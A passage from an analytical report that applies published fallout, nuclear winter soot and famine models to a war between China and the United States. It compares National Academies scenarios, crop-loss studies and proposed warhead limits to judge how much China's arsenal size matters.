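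Attacking today's 320 silos in the same way would take 640 warheads. The 50 extra silos might not add many deaths, because 42 of them are at Hami, far to the west, and only eight at Ordos. In the simulation, Ordos had fewer than a third of the silos, but strikes on it caused 70 percent of the deaths. That is roughly 39,000 deaths per silo at Ordos, compared with 7,000 per silo in the other two fields.

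### More silos, more incoming warheads

Destroying China's missile silos would use up American warheads, but the strikes would also spread fallout over China. If the United States attacked the desert silo fields now, millions of Chinese people downwind could die, even if it targeted no cities and China never fired a missile. A larger arsenal can therefore increase the losses of the country that owns it.

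Empty silos could also raise the death toll. Kristensen and colleagues found in 2006 that if China built 20 decoys beside its 20 real silos, and the United States attacked all 40, average deaths would rise from 3.5 million to 7.7 million. Launching on warning would not protect people either, since the warheads would still explode at the silos after the Chinese missiles had left.

The location of the silos may matter more than their number. The simulated attack on Henan in the 2006 study killed about 175,000 people per warhead, compared with an average of about 8,500 per warhead for the desert fields when people take shelter. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models, especially in how they treat shelter, but Henan is also much more densely populated than the area around the desert fields. The desert silos could even save Chinese lives if they drew American warheads away from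 targets in populated provinces, though that seems less likely if the United States had enough warheads to attack both.

The silos might also make an attack less likely, for example by convincing American leaders that they could not destroy China's force. Fallout models can estimate how many people an attack would kill, but not whether the silos make one more or less likely. Chinese planners could reasonably accept a higher death toll if war came, provided they thought the silos made war less likely.

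### Shelter, hospitals and what the counts leave out

In Philippe and Stepanov's results, taking shelter reduces average deaths by almost three quarters. But people would need to know that fallout was coming and stay inside while it was most dangerous, possibly without electricity or running water. Someone who went out early to look for food or family would lose some of the protection.

Official estimates have changed enormously when analysts questioned such assumptions. In March 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a limited Soviet attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. That September he estimated that an attack on American ICBMs would kill about a million people and attacks on bomber bases another 500,000. Outside experts objected that the Pentagon had assumed well-stocked shelters and an attacker who was not trying to destroy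 as many American missiles and bombers as possible. In 1975 the Pentagon raised its estimate to between 3.2 and 16.3 million deaths, for attacks that also included submarine bases. Daugherty and colleagues, who recount this history, calculated 13 to 34 million deaths for a similar attack.

These estimates leave out most of what would happen to the survivors. Hospitals would lose staff, buildings and power just as millions of people needed treatment. *Improving Nuclear Disaster Preparedness Through Synoptic Weather Analysis* (Taylor, 2023) estimated that after a single nuclear explosion, the US state of Georgia would have enough staffed beds for only about a quarter of the patients who needed immediate care. After an attack on 20 or 30 cities, far less help would come from elsewhere. Toon and colleagues thought their death rates might be too low because survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki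 may have had better access to medical care than people in a modern megacity would. If half of the 57.4 million injured in Plan A later died, its death toll would rise from 34 to 63 million.

People who escaped injury could still die if food deliveries, clean water or medicines stopped. Kristensen and colleagues wrote that two 4-megaton explosions high above the United States could disable communications and electronics across the country. The range of that effect is uncertain, and Wellerstein left it out of NUKEMAP partly because he feared overstating or understating it. None of the models described here estimates how many people would die if a government could no longer organise relief. The chairs of the National Academies committee wrote in the preface to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that nobody had yet quantified nuclear war's effects on services such as medical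 care, food supply and transport.

Daugherty and colleagues thought deaths from exposure, starvation and disease could be "as great as or greater than" the direct deaths they calculated. They did not model those deaths, or the effects of smoke from burning cities on harvests in countries that were not hit.

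## Smoke and climate models

Smoke from burning cities could cool countries thousands of kilometres from the war, an effect that scientists in the early 1980s named *nuclear winter*. Its severity depends mainly on soot, the black carbon particles in smoke, because they absorb sunlight. Researchers measure soot in teragrams (Tg), each a million tonnes.

How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most particles within a week or so. The stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 km up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts the soot further. Soot that a fire sends only to the upper troposphere can therefore still reach the stratosphere.

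In a June 2025 review, the National Academies compiled results from several climate models that started with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere. In the second year, about 3.5 Tg was still in the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface received about 10 watts per square metre less sunlight, a loss of around 5 percent. Land cools within weeks but oceans take years, so global average cooling peaked two to four years after the war, at about 1.4 °C. In one of the models, northern land between 30 and 60 degrees of latitude cooled by 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter. Less water evaporates from a colder surface, so global rainfall would fall by roughly 5 percent in this case. The hot soot would also destroy ozone, letting more ultraviolet light through.

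### Soot as a product of five numbers

The amount of soot that matters for the climate can be written as a product:

area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that rises high enough

Suppose 100 Chinese warheads of 425 kilotons explode over 100 separate urban areas. The Hiroshima firestorm covered 11.65 km². Each new fire would cover about 110 km² if burned area grows with yield as blast damage does, or about 330 km² if it grows as heat damage does. This example assumes 200 km² per fire and 20 kg of fuel per square metre, near the top of the 14 to 21 kg that one survey found for American cities. It also assumes that half of the fuel burns, each kilogram burned makes 20 grams of soot, and 80 percent of the soot rises to the upper troposphere or higher.

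100 × 200 million m² × 20 kg × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 3.2 billion kg, or 3.2 Tg

For small amounts of soot, the compiled climate models give about 0.27 °C of cooling per teragram, so 3.2 Tg would cool the world by about 0.9 °C. The next table shows the results of changing one value at a time, and then all of them together.

| Assumption | Soot (Tg) |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.2 |
| Each fire covers 110 km² | 1.8 |
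| Each fire covers 330 km² | 5.3 |
| 14 kg of fuel per square metre | 2.2 |
| 55 kg of fuel per square metre | 8.8 |
| All the fuel burns | 6.4 |
| 7.7 g of soot per kilogram burned | 1.2 |
| 28% of the soot rises | 1.1 |
| All the low values together | 0.17 |
| All the high values together | 29 |

The same 100 warheads could have no measurable effect on the climate or cool the world by several degrees. Both extremes are unlikely, since each needs every factor to be at its limit at once, but the values come from published work. The 55 kg figure, for example, multiplies a 2007 estimate by Toon and colleagues of 11 tonnes of fuel per city dweller by 5,000 people per square kilometre. A later study of Washington, D.C., which the National Academies cite, found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

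### What the climate models found

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the study that made nuclear winter famous. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton Soviet-American war produced about 225 Tg of smoke, including 70 Tg of soot, and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C for months. Their model was very simple by today's standards. It treated the atmosphere as a single column and left out the oceans, which would have kept coastal regions warmer.

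Larger assessments followed from late 1984, and Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reviewed them. They moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still expected a major war to be catastrophic for the climate, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

Research revived in 2007 with much better climate models. These models suggested that a smaller amount of soot could cool the Earth for longer, because sunlight would lift it into the stratosphere and keep it there. In the 1983 scenario, only about 3.5 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere. In a common modern scenario, India and Pakistan fight a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. This puts 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere, and most of it then rises into the stratosphere.

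Toon, Robock and Turco's 2008 study estimated that a much larger war, with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, 1,100 of them used on China, would produce about 180 Tg of soot. Robock's group had already simulated the climate after 150 Tg and found average global cooling of 7 to 8 °C, with 4 °C remaining after a decade. In 2019, Coupe and colleagues simulated 150 Tg again, for a war between the United States and Russia, and found that summer temperatures would drop below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls their study a replay of the 1983 one with an updated threat and modern climate models.

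| Study | War | Soot (Tg) | Average global cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turco, Sagan and colleagues, 1983 | US–Soviet, 5,000 megatons | 70 | Land at −15 to −25 °C | Months |
| Models compiled by the National Academies | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 1.4 °C | About 7–10 years |
| Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008 | US–Russia, with attacks on China and others, 4,400 weapons | 180 (climate simulated for 150) | 7–8 °C | Over a decade |
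| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | US–Russia | 150 | About 9–10 °C | About a decade |

(The cooling for Coupe and colleagues is an approximate value from the National Academies' compilation, which relies on the same climate model for large amounts of soot.)

The two 150 Tg simulations agree well, which is good evidence of how the climate would respond to that much soot, but not that a war would produce it, because the researchers gave both models 150 Tg as an input. The war scenario from 2008 also now looks too large, since it uses 4,400 weapons and the United States and Russia have 3,566 deployed today.

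Raising the soot from 5 to 150 Tg, a factor of 30, increases cooling only about sevenfold, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, additional smoke has less light left to block. The first 10 or 20 Tg therefore cause a disproportionate share of the harm.

Model estimates differ more on how long the soot would last. For the same 5 Tg, soot in the stratosphere falls to about a third after two or three years in one model and about eight years in another. Harvests could therefore be poor for a few years or for a decade.

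### The dispute over fire

The best-known challenge to the 5 Tg scenario came from Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2018 they modelled the fire after a 15-kiloton explosion in a suburban part of Atlanta and applied the result to 100 explosions in India and Pakistan. In their worst case the fires produced 3.69 Tg of soot, not far below the usual 5 Tg, but most of it stayed too low in the atmosphere to last. Only about 0.8 Tg entered the stratosphere at first, and they concluded that a nuclear winter was very unlikely.

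Alan Robock and colleagues replied that an Atlanta suburb has much less to burn than the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. They also objected that the simulated fire ran for only 40 minutes. The 1943 Hamburg firestorm supports this second objection, since it peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours.

Reisner and colleagues then tried much higher fuel loads and still found little soot reaching the stratosphere. That is hard to reconcile with Hiroshima, where a weapon of about 15 kilotons started a firestorm. But Nagasaki had no firestorm, and its fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, probably because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

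Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that smoke from intense fires in fuel-rich cities could reach the upper troposphere and cool the climate. When they assumed about 10 kg of fuel per square metre, close to the figure Reisner and colleagues had used, the smoke stayed low and had no global effect. Several studies also found that moisture can raise a smoke plume by several kilometres, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. The Los Alamos fire model left out this effect, so it probably underestimated the plume's height.

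The amount of fuel seems to be the crux. Researchers who studied the fires of the Second World War concluded that a firestorm needs four conditions:

- at least about 40 kg of fuel per square metre
- half of the buildings in the area on fire at once
- wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of more than 1.3 km²

The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most studies assume that every explosion starts a firestorm, which the committee considers unlikely. But a fire that doesn't meet the conditions could still matter, since some large wildfires have put smoke into the stratosphere without a firestorm.

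The committee also questioned how much soot a burning city makes. In a 2019 study, Toon's group assumed 20 grams per kilogram of fuel, more than 2.6 times the average measured for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forests. To set an upper limit, Reisner and colleagues treated all the carbon in the fuel as soot, which amounts to 1,000 grams per kilogram. With the measured value for buildings, their 3.69 Tg would shrink to about 0.03 Tg. If both groups had used the same soot yield, their totals would therefore have differed much more.

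Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported the nuclear winter findings, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly criticised them. Ross argues that the laboratories have an institutional interest in playing down the danger, because severe cooling would undermine the case for a nuclear first strike. This split doesn't settle which side is right. Researchers can check the laboratories' points about fuel and soot, and Livermore's own results partly supported the laboratories' critics.

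### Evidence from real fires

The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 were the best recent test of whether sunlight can lift smoke. Satellites tracked one plume as it rose from 14 km in January 2020 to about 30 km in March. The National Academies committee estimated that about 28 percent of the smoke reached the stratosphere, but the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. Some fires were too weak to send smoke that high, so the share from the most intense ones was probably larger.

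The smoke was only about 2.5 percent black carbon, and most of the rest was organic material. Many nuclear war simulations assume pure black carbon, which absorbs more sunlight and so rises faster and stays up longer. City smoke might have a higher share of black carbon than forest smoke, but nobody has measured it in a city fire this large. Organic material also blocks sunlight. In one simulation, adding 15 Tg of it to 5 Tg of soot blocked about 20 percent more sunlight in the first year, while in another model the increase was 75 percent.

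Ordinary wildfires also show why the height of smoke matters so much. By one estimate, the world's fires emit about 3.9 Tg of black carbon every year, nearly as much as in the India–Pakistan scenario, but they don't cause a nuclear winter because most of it stays low and rain soon removes it.

The bombing of Japan is a weaker test. Between February and August 1945, American air raids burned 461 km² in 69 cities, and Robock and a colleague could not detect any resulting cooling. But if the fires burned Hiroshima's estimated fuel load of 39 kg per square metre and produced the usual 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, they would have made only about 0.4 Tg of soot. Even if most of it had reached the stratosphere, the cooling would have been about a tenth of a degree, which is easy to miss among normal changes in the weather.

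### The National Academies study

Congress asked for the June 2025 study, and the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories paid for it. The 15-member committee included a Livermore scientist and the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon. It assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons and proposed four scenarios for other researchers to model. The committee ran no models itself and did not say how much cooling any of the scenarios would cause.

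| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | Yield used in or near cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large war, based on US and Russian arsenals | 2,000 | 400 | 88 megatons |
| Moderate war, based on US and Chinese arsenals | 400 | 180 | 84 megatons |
| Regional war, based on Indian and Pakistani arsenals | 150 | 20 | 0.4 megatons |
| Single demonstration explosion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The last column is calculated from the committee's numbers of warheads at each yield.)

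These scenarios differ sharply from earlier ones, especially for the regional war. Climate researchers had usually assumed that all 100 weapons would hit Indian and Pakistani cities, producing 5 Tg of soot. The committee expects attackers to aim mostly at military targets, many of which are in places with little to burn. If each city explosion produced as much soot as in the earlier scenarios, 20 of them would produce about 1 Tg and cool the world by roughly 0.3 °C.

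The committee concluded that scientists understand the climate's response relatively well but know much less about which weapons a country would use, how the fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would react. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next, so an accurate climate model can't correct for a bad estimate of the fuel.

The committee thought a large war with many explosions in fuel-rich areas might cool the whole planet for years. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the study's launch that only the larger scenarios were likely to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that the outcome of a smaller war was "context dependent".

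The report is inconsistent about regional wars. Its climate chapter states that a regional war "would not be expected to produce significant stratospheric aerosol loads" and therefore would not affect the global climate, but its concluding chapter says that even a regional war would cause substantial drops in temperature. This is probably because the concluding chapter relies on studies that start with 5 Tg of soot already high in the atmosphere, while the climate chapter reflects doubts about whether the soot would rise that high.

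The committee's main recommendation was *model intercomparisons*, in which several research groups run the same scenario on different models and compare the results. Climate scientists have long done this for global warming. The comparisons would cover each link, starting with scenarios, fuel and fire, and each group would pass a range of results to the next. Comparing only the climate models would leave out the links with the largest errors.

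A United Nations scientific panel is also studying the effects of nuclear war, from local to global. Ross expects the panel to report in 2027. Its study will be the UN's first on the environmental effects of nuclear war since 1988.

### How much soot a war with China could make

China's 620 warheads are about six times as many as the 100 weapons in the usual India–Pakistan scenario, and their total yield is about 200 times as large. Neither ratio is a sound basis for estimating how much soot they would produce.

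The targets matter more. The simulated American attack on China's desert silos described in the last section would now take 640 warheads, but a desert has so little to burn that they might produce less soot than 20 small weapons used on crowded cities. Some scientists call nuclear war "self-assured destruction", because smoke from even a successful first strike would harm the attacker. That argument is weak for an attack limited to the desert silos, but stronger for one that also includes command centres, ports and bases near Chinese cities.

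The National Academies' scenarios lead to a similar conclusion about warhead numbers. The war based on American and Chinese arsenals has a fifth as many warheads as the one based on American and Russian arsenals, but almost the same total yield in or near cities. If the fires grew in proportion to yield, the two wars could produce similar amounts of smoke from cities. The smaller war might produce less, because 150 of its 180 urban warheads would explode at or near the ground, where buildings and hills block more of the heat. The committee also describes its numbers as notional, so the comparison is a reason to model the Chinese case properly rather than an estimate of its effects.

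As a rough estimate using the worked example's starting values, each Chinese warhead used on an American city would add about 0.03 Tg of smoke. The 30 warheads that might get through after an American attack in a crisis would produce about 1 Tg and cool the world by roughly 0.3 °C. The total would be 0.05 Tg if every input were set to its low value and about 9 Tg if every input were set to its high value.

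If China fired first and 327 warheads arrived, the starting values would give about 10 Tg of soot and 2 to 3 °C of cooling, and the low values would give about 0.5 Tg. The high values can't apply to an attack of this size, because they would require fires over 108,000 km² with 5,000 people per square kilometre. That is 540 million people, far more than live in the United States. Soot, like deaths, would rise more slowly than the number of warheads, because the later targets would have less fuel.

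Much of the soot in a nuclear war between China and the United States could come from American weapons. Toon, Robock and Turco estimated that the 144 warheads on one American submarine could produce 23 Tg of soot if used on Chinese cities, but about 10 Tg if used on Russian ones. The estimates differ because they assumed that more crowded cities contain more flammable material.

That assumption may not hold for modern Chinese cities. Surveys found about 25 kg of fuel per square metre of floor in homes in Zhejiang province and 64 kg in Beijing. A tower has many floors on a small plot, so the fuel per square metre of land could be very high, but parks and roads between the towers would lower the average. Concrete walls do not burn, and if they collapsed they could bury some of the fuel. Nobody knows how a district of concrete towers would burn after a nuclear explosion. For a war with China,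 that uncertainty probably matters more than whether China has 500 warheads or 700.

China's build-up could still make the climate effects worse. If China had 1,000 warheads and each side used 500, the total used would be 1,000, compared with 400 in the National Academies' scenario. Soot would increase substantially if the extra warheads hit cities that would otherwise have been spared, and much less if they hit silos or places that had already burned. Even a few extra teragrams of soot could matter, because each added teragram causes more cooling when there is little soot, and a drop of one or two degrees could damage harvests.

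## Famine, and how deaths rise with the number of weapons

If a war put enough soot into the stratosphere, hunger could kill more people than the explosions, and many of those who starved would live in countries where no bomb fell. Much of the recent research builds on a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They estimated how much food each country would have left after the release of six different amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg.

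### From cooling to lost harvests

Xia and colleagues simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat with a crop model, which uses a climate model's temperature, rain and sunlight for each part of the map to calculate how plants grow. Plants mature more slowly in the cold, so a crop may not ripen before the season ends. Temperatures over the world's cropland fell by up to 1.5 °C in the simulation with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8 °C in the one with 150 Tg.

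With 5 Tg, the calories from these crops fell by 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 Tg the loss reached about 50 percent, and with 150 Tg about 90 percent. Even the 7 percent loss would be larger than any since UN records began in 1961.

Other crop models give similar results. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* that output in the worst year fell by 23 percent with 16 Tg, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* gives maize losses of 7 percent with 5 Tg and 80 percent with 150 Tg, and a recovery time of 7 to 12 years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many studies in this field use the same underlying climate data, as Jehn (2026) points out in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*.

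Until recently, nobody had checked nuclear winter crop models by growing staple crops under the conditions they simulate. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that imitated the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under the simulated tropical conditions, wheat produced about 60 percent of the global average yield. Under the temperate conditions, its stems collapsed under their own weight, which would make much of the grain hard to harvest by machine. Crop models leave out this collapse, so they may overestimate temperate wheat harvests. The experiment was very small, with only three pots of wheat for each watering level in the tropical chamber.

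### From lost harvests to deaths

Xia and colleagues applied the average loss for their four crops to all other crops. They estimated meat and milk production from the remaining grass and feed, and used a separate model for fish. Fish catches fell less than crop production, but fish provide too few calories to make up for the lost food.

The number of deaths depends on how people use and share the food. The study's main results assume that all international food trade stops, and that people use up stored food in the first year and eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to stay alive and work while underweight, and everyone else gets nothing.

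For example, suppose a country of 100 million people normally eats 2,310 kilocalories per person a day and loses half of its food. The remaining food would be enough to feed 60 million people at the survival level, and the other 40 million would starve. Sharing it equally would be worse in this case, because each person would get 1,155 kilocalories a day, barely as much as a body burns at rest.

Eating livestock feed would help much more in some countries than in others. With 16 Tg of soot, Americans would have 46 percent less food if they kept feeding animals as usual, but almost as much as before if they ate half of the feed grain themselves. The same change would reduce China's loss only from 47 to 41 percent.

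### Deaths from 100, 500 and 4,400 weapons

The table below gives the study's results for each war. All the weapons explode over urban targets. The wars with 100 to 500 weapons are between India and Pakistan, and the war with 4,400 also includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several American allies.

| Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (Tg) | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years | Share of world population |
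|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

(The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the countries studied in 2010. Adding the two death columns would count some people twice, because the food calculation does not subtract those whom the explosions kill.)

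In these results, the first few hundred weapons do more damage per weapon than later ones. Going from 100 to 250 weapons of the same yield more than triples the number of people without food. Going from 250 to 500 weapons of 100 kilotons raises that number by a fifth, and going from 500 to 4,400 roughly doubles it. Between 100 and 250 weapons, each additional weapon leaves about 4.5 million more people without food, compared with about 0.7 million between 500 and 4,400. Later weapons add less because they hit places with less to burn, each extra teragram of soot blocks less additional sunlight, and fewer people are left to starve.

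The number of people without food also depends on the weapons' yield. It ranges from 0.9 to 2.1 billion across the three wars with 250 weapons, a larger difference than between the wars with 250 and 500 weapons of 100 kilotons.

The figure for 100 weapons depends more on the assumption that trade stops than on the soot. By the study's calculation, about 5 percent of people, or roughly 350 million, would lack food if trade stopped and harvests stayed normal. The table's figure is lower, at 255 million, because people in that scenario also eat half of the livestock grain. If trade continued and countries shared their food, there would be enough for everyone with 5 Tg of soot.

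### Which rows resemble China's arsenal

By number alone, China's stockpile of about 620 warheads is closest to the row with 500 weapons. If China fired all its ICBMs in a first strike, 327 warheads might arrive, which is between the rows for 250 and 500. Going from 500 to 1,000 weapons would raise the number of people without food by about a quarter, assuming a smooth curve between the last two rows. So if China used its whole arsenal on cities, having 1,000 warheads would make the famine worse than it would be today, but far less than twice as bad.

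Matching by number is only a rough guide, because the table assumes that every weapon hits a city. Many Chinese warheads might never be launched, and others might be used on military bases. Most Chinese warheads also have about four times the yield of the largest ones in the table, and American cities may burn differently from Indian and Pakistani ones.

Matching by soot is better, but estimates of soot are very uncertain. The starting values in the last section gave about 10 Tg of soot for 327 Chinese warheads on American cities. A straight line between the rows for 5 and 16 Tg gives about 560 million people without food. The 30 warheads that might arrive after an American first strike in a crisis would produce about 1 Tg, less than any scenario in the study.

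American weapons could easily have a larger effect than this. One American submarine's warheads might produce 23 Tg of soot over Chinese cities. That alone falls between the rows for 16 and 27 Tg, which correspond to roughly 0.9 and 1.4 billion people without food. The famine after a war between China and the United States could therefore depend more on American targeting than on how many warheads China owns.

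China would also be one of the countries most exposed to the cooling. The next table shows the change in food calories in the second year, assuming no trade and that people eat half of the grain otherwise fed to livestock.

| Soot (Tg) | China | United States | Russia | India | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2% | +71% | +25% | −1% | +14% |
| 16 | −41% | about 0 | −56% | about 0 | −6% |
| 47 | −82% | −79% | −89% | −18% | −37% |
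| 150 | −100% | −99% | −99% | −65% | −77% |

(Gains are possible because eating grain directly provides more calories than feeding it to animals.)

With 16 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, China would lose two fifths of its food even if no weapon hit it. India is warmer, so it would lose almost none of its food to the change in climate.

### The proposed limit of 100 weapons

If soot from a country's own attack could starve its own people, using more than a certain number of weapons may be self-defeating. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018) puts that number at 100 for any state. Earlier proposals had set limits for the whole world, one of 100 weapons and another of 50.

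They assumed that the attacker's weapons all hit their targets and that nobody retaliated. They asked whether 100 weapons would be enough to deter an attack, using China as the hardest case because it was the most populous country. They estimated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill 34 million people there, about 2.5 percent of the population, and judged this more than enough to deter an attack.

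Next they looked at the harm to the attacker. They thought even a 10 percent fall in world food production could cause trade to collapse, along with the industries that supply fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. If Chinese farms went back to pre-industrial yields, about 60 percent of the population would die, or 70 percent with the smaller harvest as well. The figure for India and Pakistan was 50 percent with the smaller harvest, while the United States, Russia and France could still feed themselves.

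Pearce and Denkenberger ran a more detailed simulation for the United States, in which it attacked another country. They assumed that soot grows only with the square root of the number of weapons.

| American weapons used abroad | Soot (Tg) | Expected starvation deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 140,000 |
| 7,000 | 30 | 5 million |

The choice of 100 weapons as a limit does not follow from these results. No Americans starve at 100 weapons, so the case against using more depends on the hardship from higher food prices, which would push about 5 percent of Americans into severe food insecurity. The study also tested nothing between 100 and 1,000 weapons, so it gives no basis for choosing a limit of 100 over one of 300.

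For China, the loss of industry accounts for 60 of the 70 percentage points, and the study assumes that loss instead of modelling it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that every unknown is set in the attacker's favour.

The most serious problem is that the limit of 100 applies to the warheads a country uses, and it may need to own many more to be able to use that many after an attack. By the earlier calculation for a first strike that spared 20 percent of the warheads, a country would need 625 to deliver 100, which is almost exactly China's stockpile. Pearce and Denkenberger recognise this and answer that countries should put their 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft that an enemy can't easily destroy, but China's submarines are not yet good enough to make that an easy choice. Another objection is that warheads used on remote silos would produce little soot, although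 Pearce and Denkenberger reply that such attacks deter less than attacks on cities.

The broader idea has more support than the number. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that China would suffer badly from 16 Tg of soot wherever the fires were. But a government may accept that using its whole arsenal would be disastrous and still want to have it, because it hopes never to use it.

### How much depends on soot

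Every death toll in this section depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers still dispute. Pearce and Denkenberger's square-root rule gives about 8 Tg of soot for 500 weapons. Xia and colleagues used 47 Tg, nearly six times as much, though both teams take nuclear winter seriously. If city fires mostly failed to lift soot that high, as the Los Alamos researchers argue, the change in climate would cause few of these deaths, but the loss of trade and industry could still cause hunger.

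### Sharing food and finding new sources

Even if the soot estimates are right, the number of deaths could be much lower. Xia and colleagues calculated that with 47 Tg of soot there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the livestock feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The same amount of soot leaves 2.5 billion people without food in the table above, and the difference comes entirely from how people use the harvest. Equal sharing is very unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

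*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) calculates what share of people could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month after 150 Tg of soot enters the atmosphere, under different adaptation measures. Each row of the table adds a measure to those above it.

| Measures | No food trade | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
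| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and less grain for animals and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing stored food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| Feeding people before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources | 68% | 109% |

The new sources, called *resilient foods*, include cold-tolerant crops in the tropics, simple greenhouses and seaweed. Factories would also make sugar from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. With all these foods and continued trade, the world could in principle feed everyone. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that such diets could be adequate, with no life-threatening deficiencies, if the response worked well.

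Changing what farmers plant would help on its own. Blouin and colleagues found in 2025 that rice and maize were good choices under mild cooling, while severe cooling required hardier crops such as rapeseed. With 150 Tg of soot, moving crops could roughly double production. But production would otherwise fall by 85 percent, so even doubled it would be less than a third of normal, too little to prevent widespread famine.

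Building the new industries fast enough would be very hard. The seaweed farms alone would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, some 300 times the world's production rate in 2016. Rivers and colleagues also assume that governments would have spent $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants before the war. Richards (2025) estimated in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* that feeding all Americans without farming would take about 16 percent of the country's annual natural gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories. The United States could afford that, but if the disaster came at a bad time of year, it might run out of stored food before the factories were ready.

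Rivers and colleagues took their crop losses from Xia's study, so an error in those losses would affect both the optimistic and the pessimistic estimates. Most of the adaptation studies also come from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that advocates preparing for such famines. Its results are best read as showing what is physically possible. Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case and their percentages as an upper limit on survival.

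### Losing trade, fuel and fertiliser

Food trade would probably shrink when countries needed it most. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled the trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a war that produced 37 Tg of soot. In the model, most countries lost at least half of their imports, mainly because the cold hit the big exporters hardest. The model cut each country's exports only in line with its harvest. Governments might stop exports altogether, as many did in 2007–08, when world food production was less than 1 percent short.

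A war between China and the United States could be especially disruptive because both are among the five countries that grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and the fighting could damage their ports, power grids and factories. Xia and colleagues did not include such damage in their analysis.

Farms also depend on diesel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn cites research suggesting that losing these supplies could cut production by up to 70 percent, with part of that loss adding to the losses from cooling. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand could grow frost-resistant wheat through a nuclear winter. But its farmers depend on imported fuel and chemicals, and losing these could undo that advantage.

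Other omissions tend to make the estimates of famine deaths too high. People who died in the explosions would not need food, and farmers would adapt even without a government plan. Nobody has worked out how all these effects would combine. The National Academies concluded that researchers can't calculate precise social or economic outcomes for any given war.

### Could famine cause human extinction?

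None of these studies predicts that famine would kill everyone. In the worst case in Xia and colleagues' table, about 1.4 billion people would still have food. Most countries would lose more than three quarters of their population, but Australia could keep feeding itself because it relies heavily on wheat, which would do relatively well there. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Rivers and colleagues found that there would be enough food for 15 percent of people if there were no trade and no adaptation.

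According to Richards, it is unknown whether modern society could survive the most extreme threats to agriculture. The food models do not include the collapse of governments or fighting over the remaining food, either of which could kill many people who might otherwise have had enough to eat. Most of the climate simulations also stop after 15 to 20 years. According to one study Jehn cites, a nuclear war would cause a mass extinction of species other than humans.

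The worst case also requires 4,400 weapons on cities, about seven times as many as China has.

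## Expert forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

The risk of nuclear war depends on both how likely a war is and how deadly it would be. A common way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of a war by the number of people it would kill. A 10 percent chance of a war that kills 10 million people and a 1 percent chance of one that kills 100 million both amount to one million expected deaths. A larger Chinese arsenal could therefore make a war deadlier and still lower the risk, if it made war much less likely.

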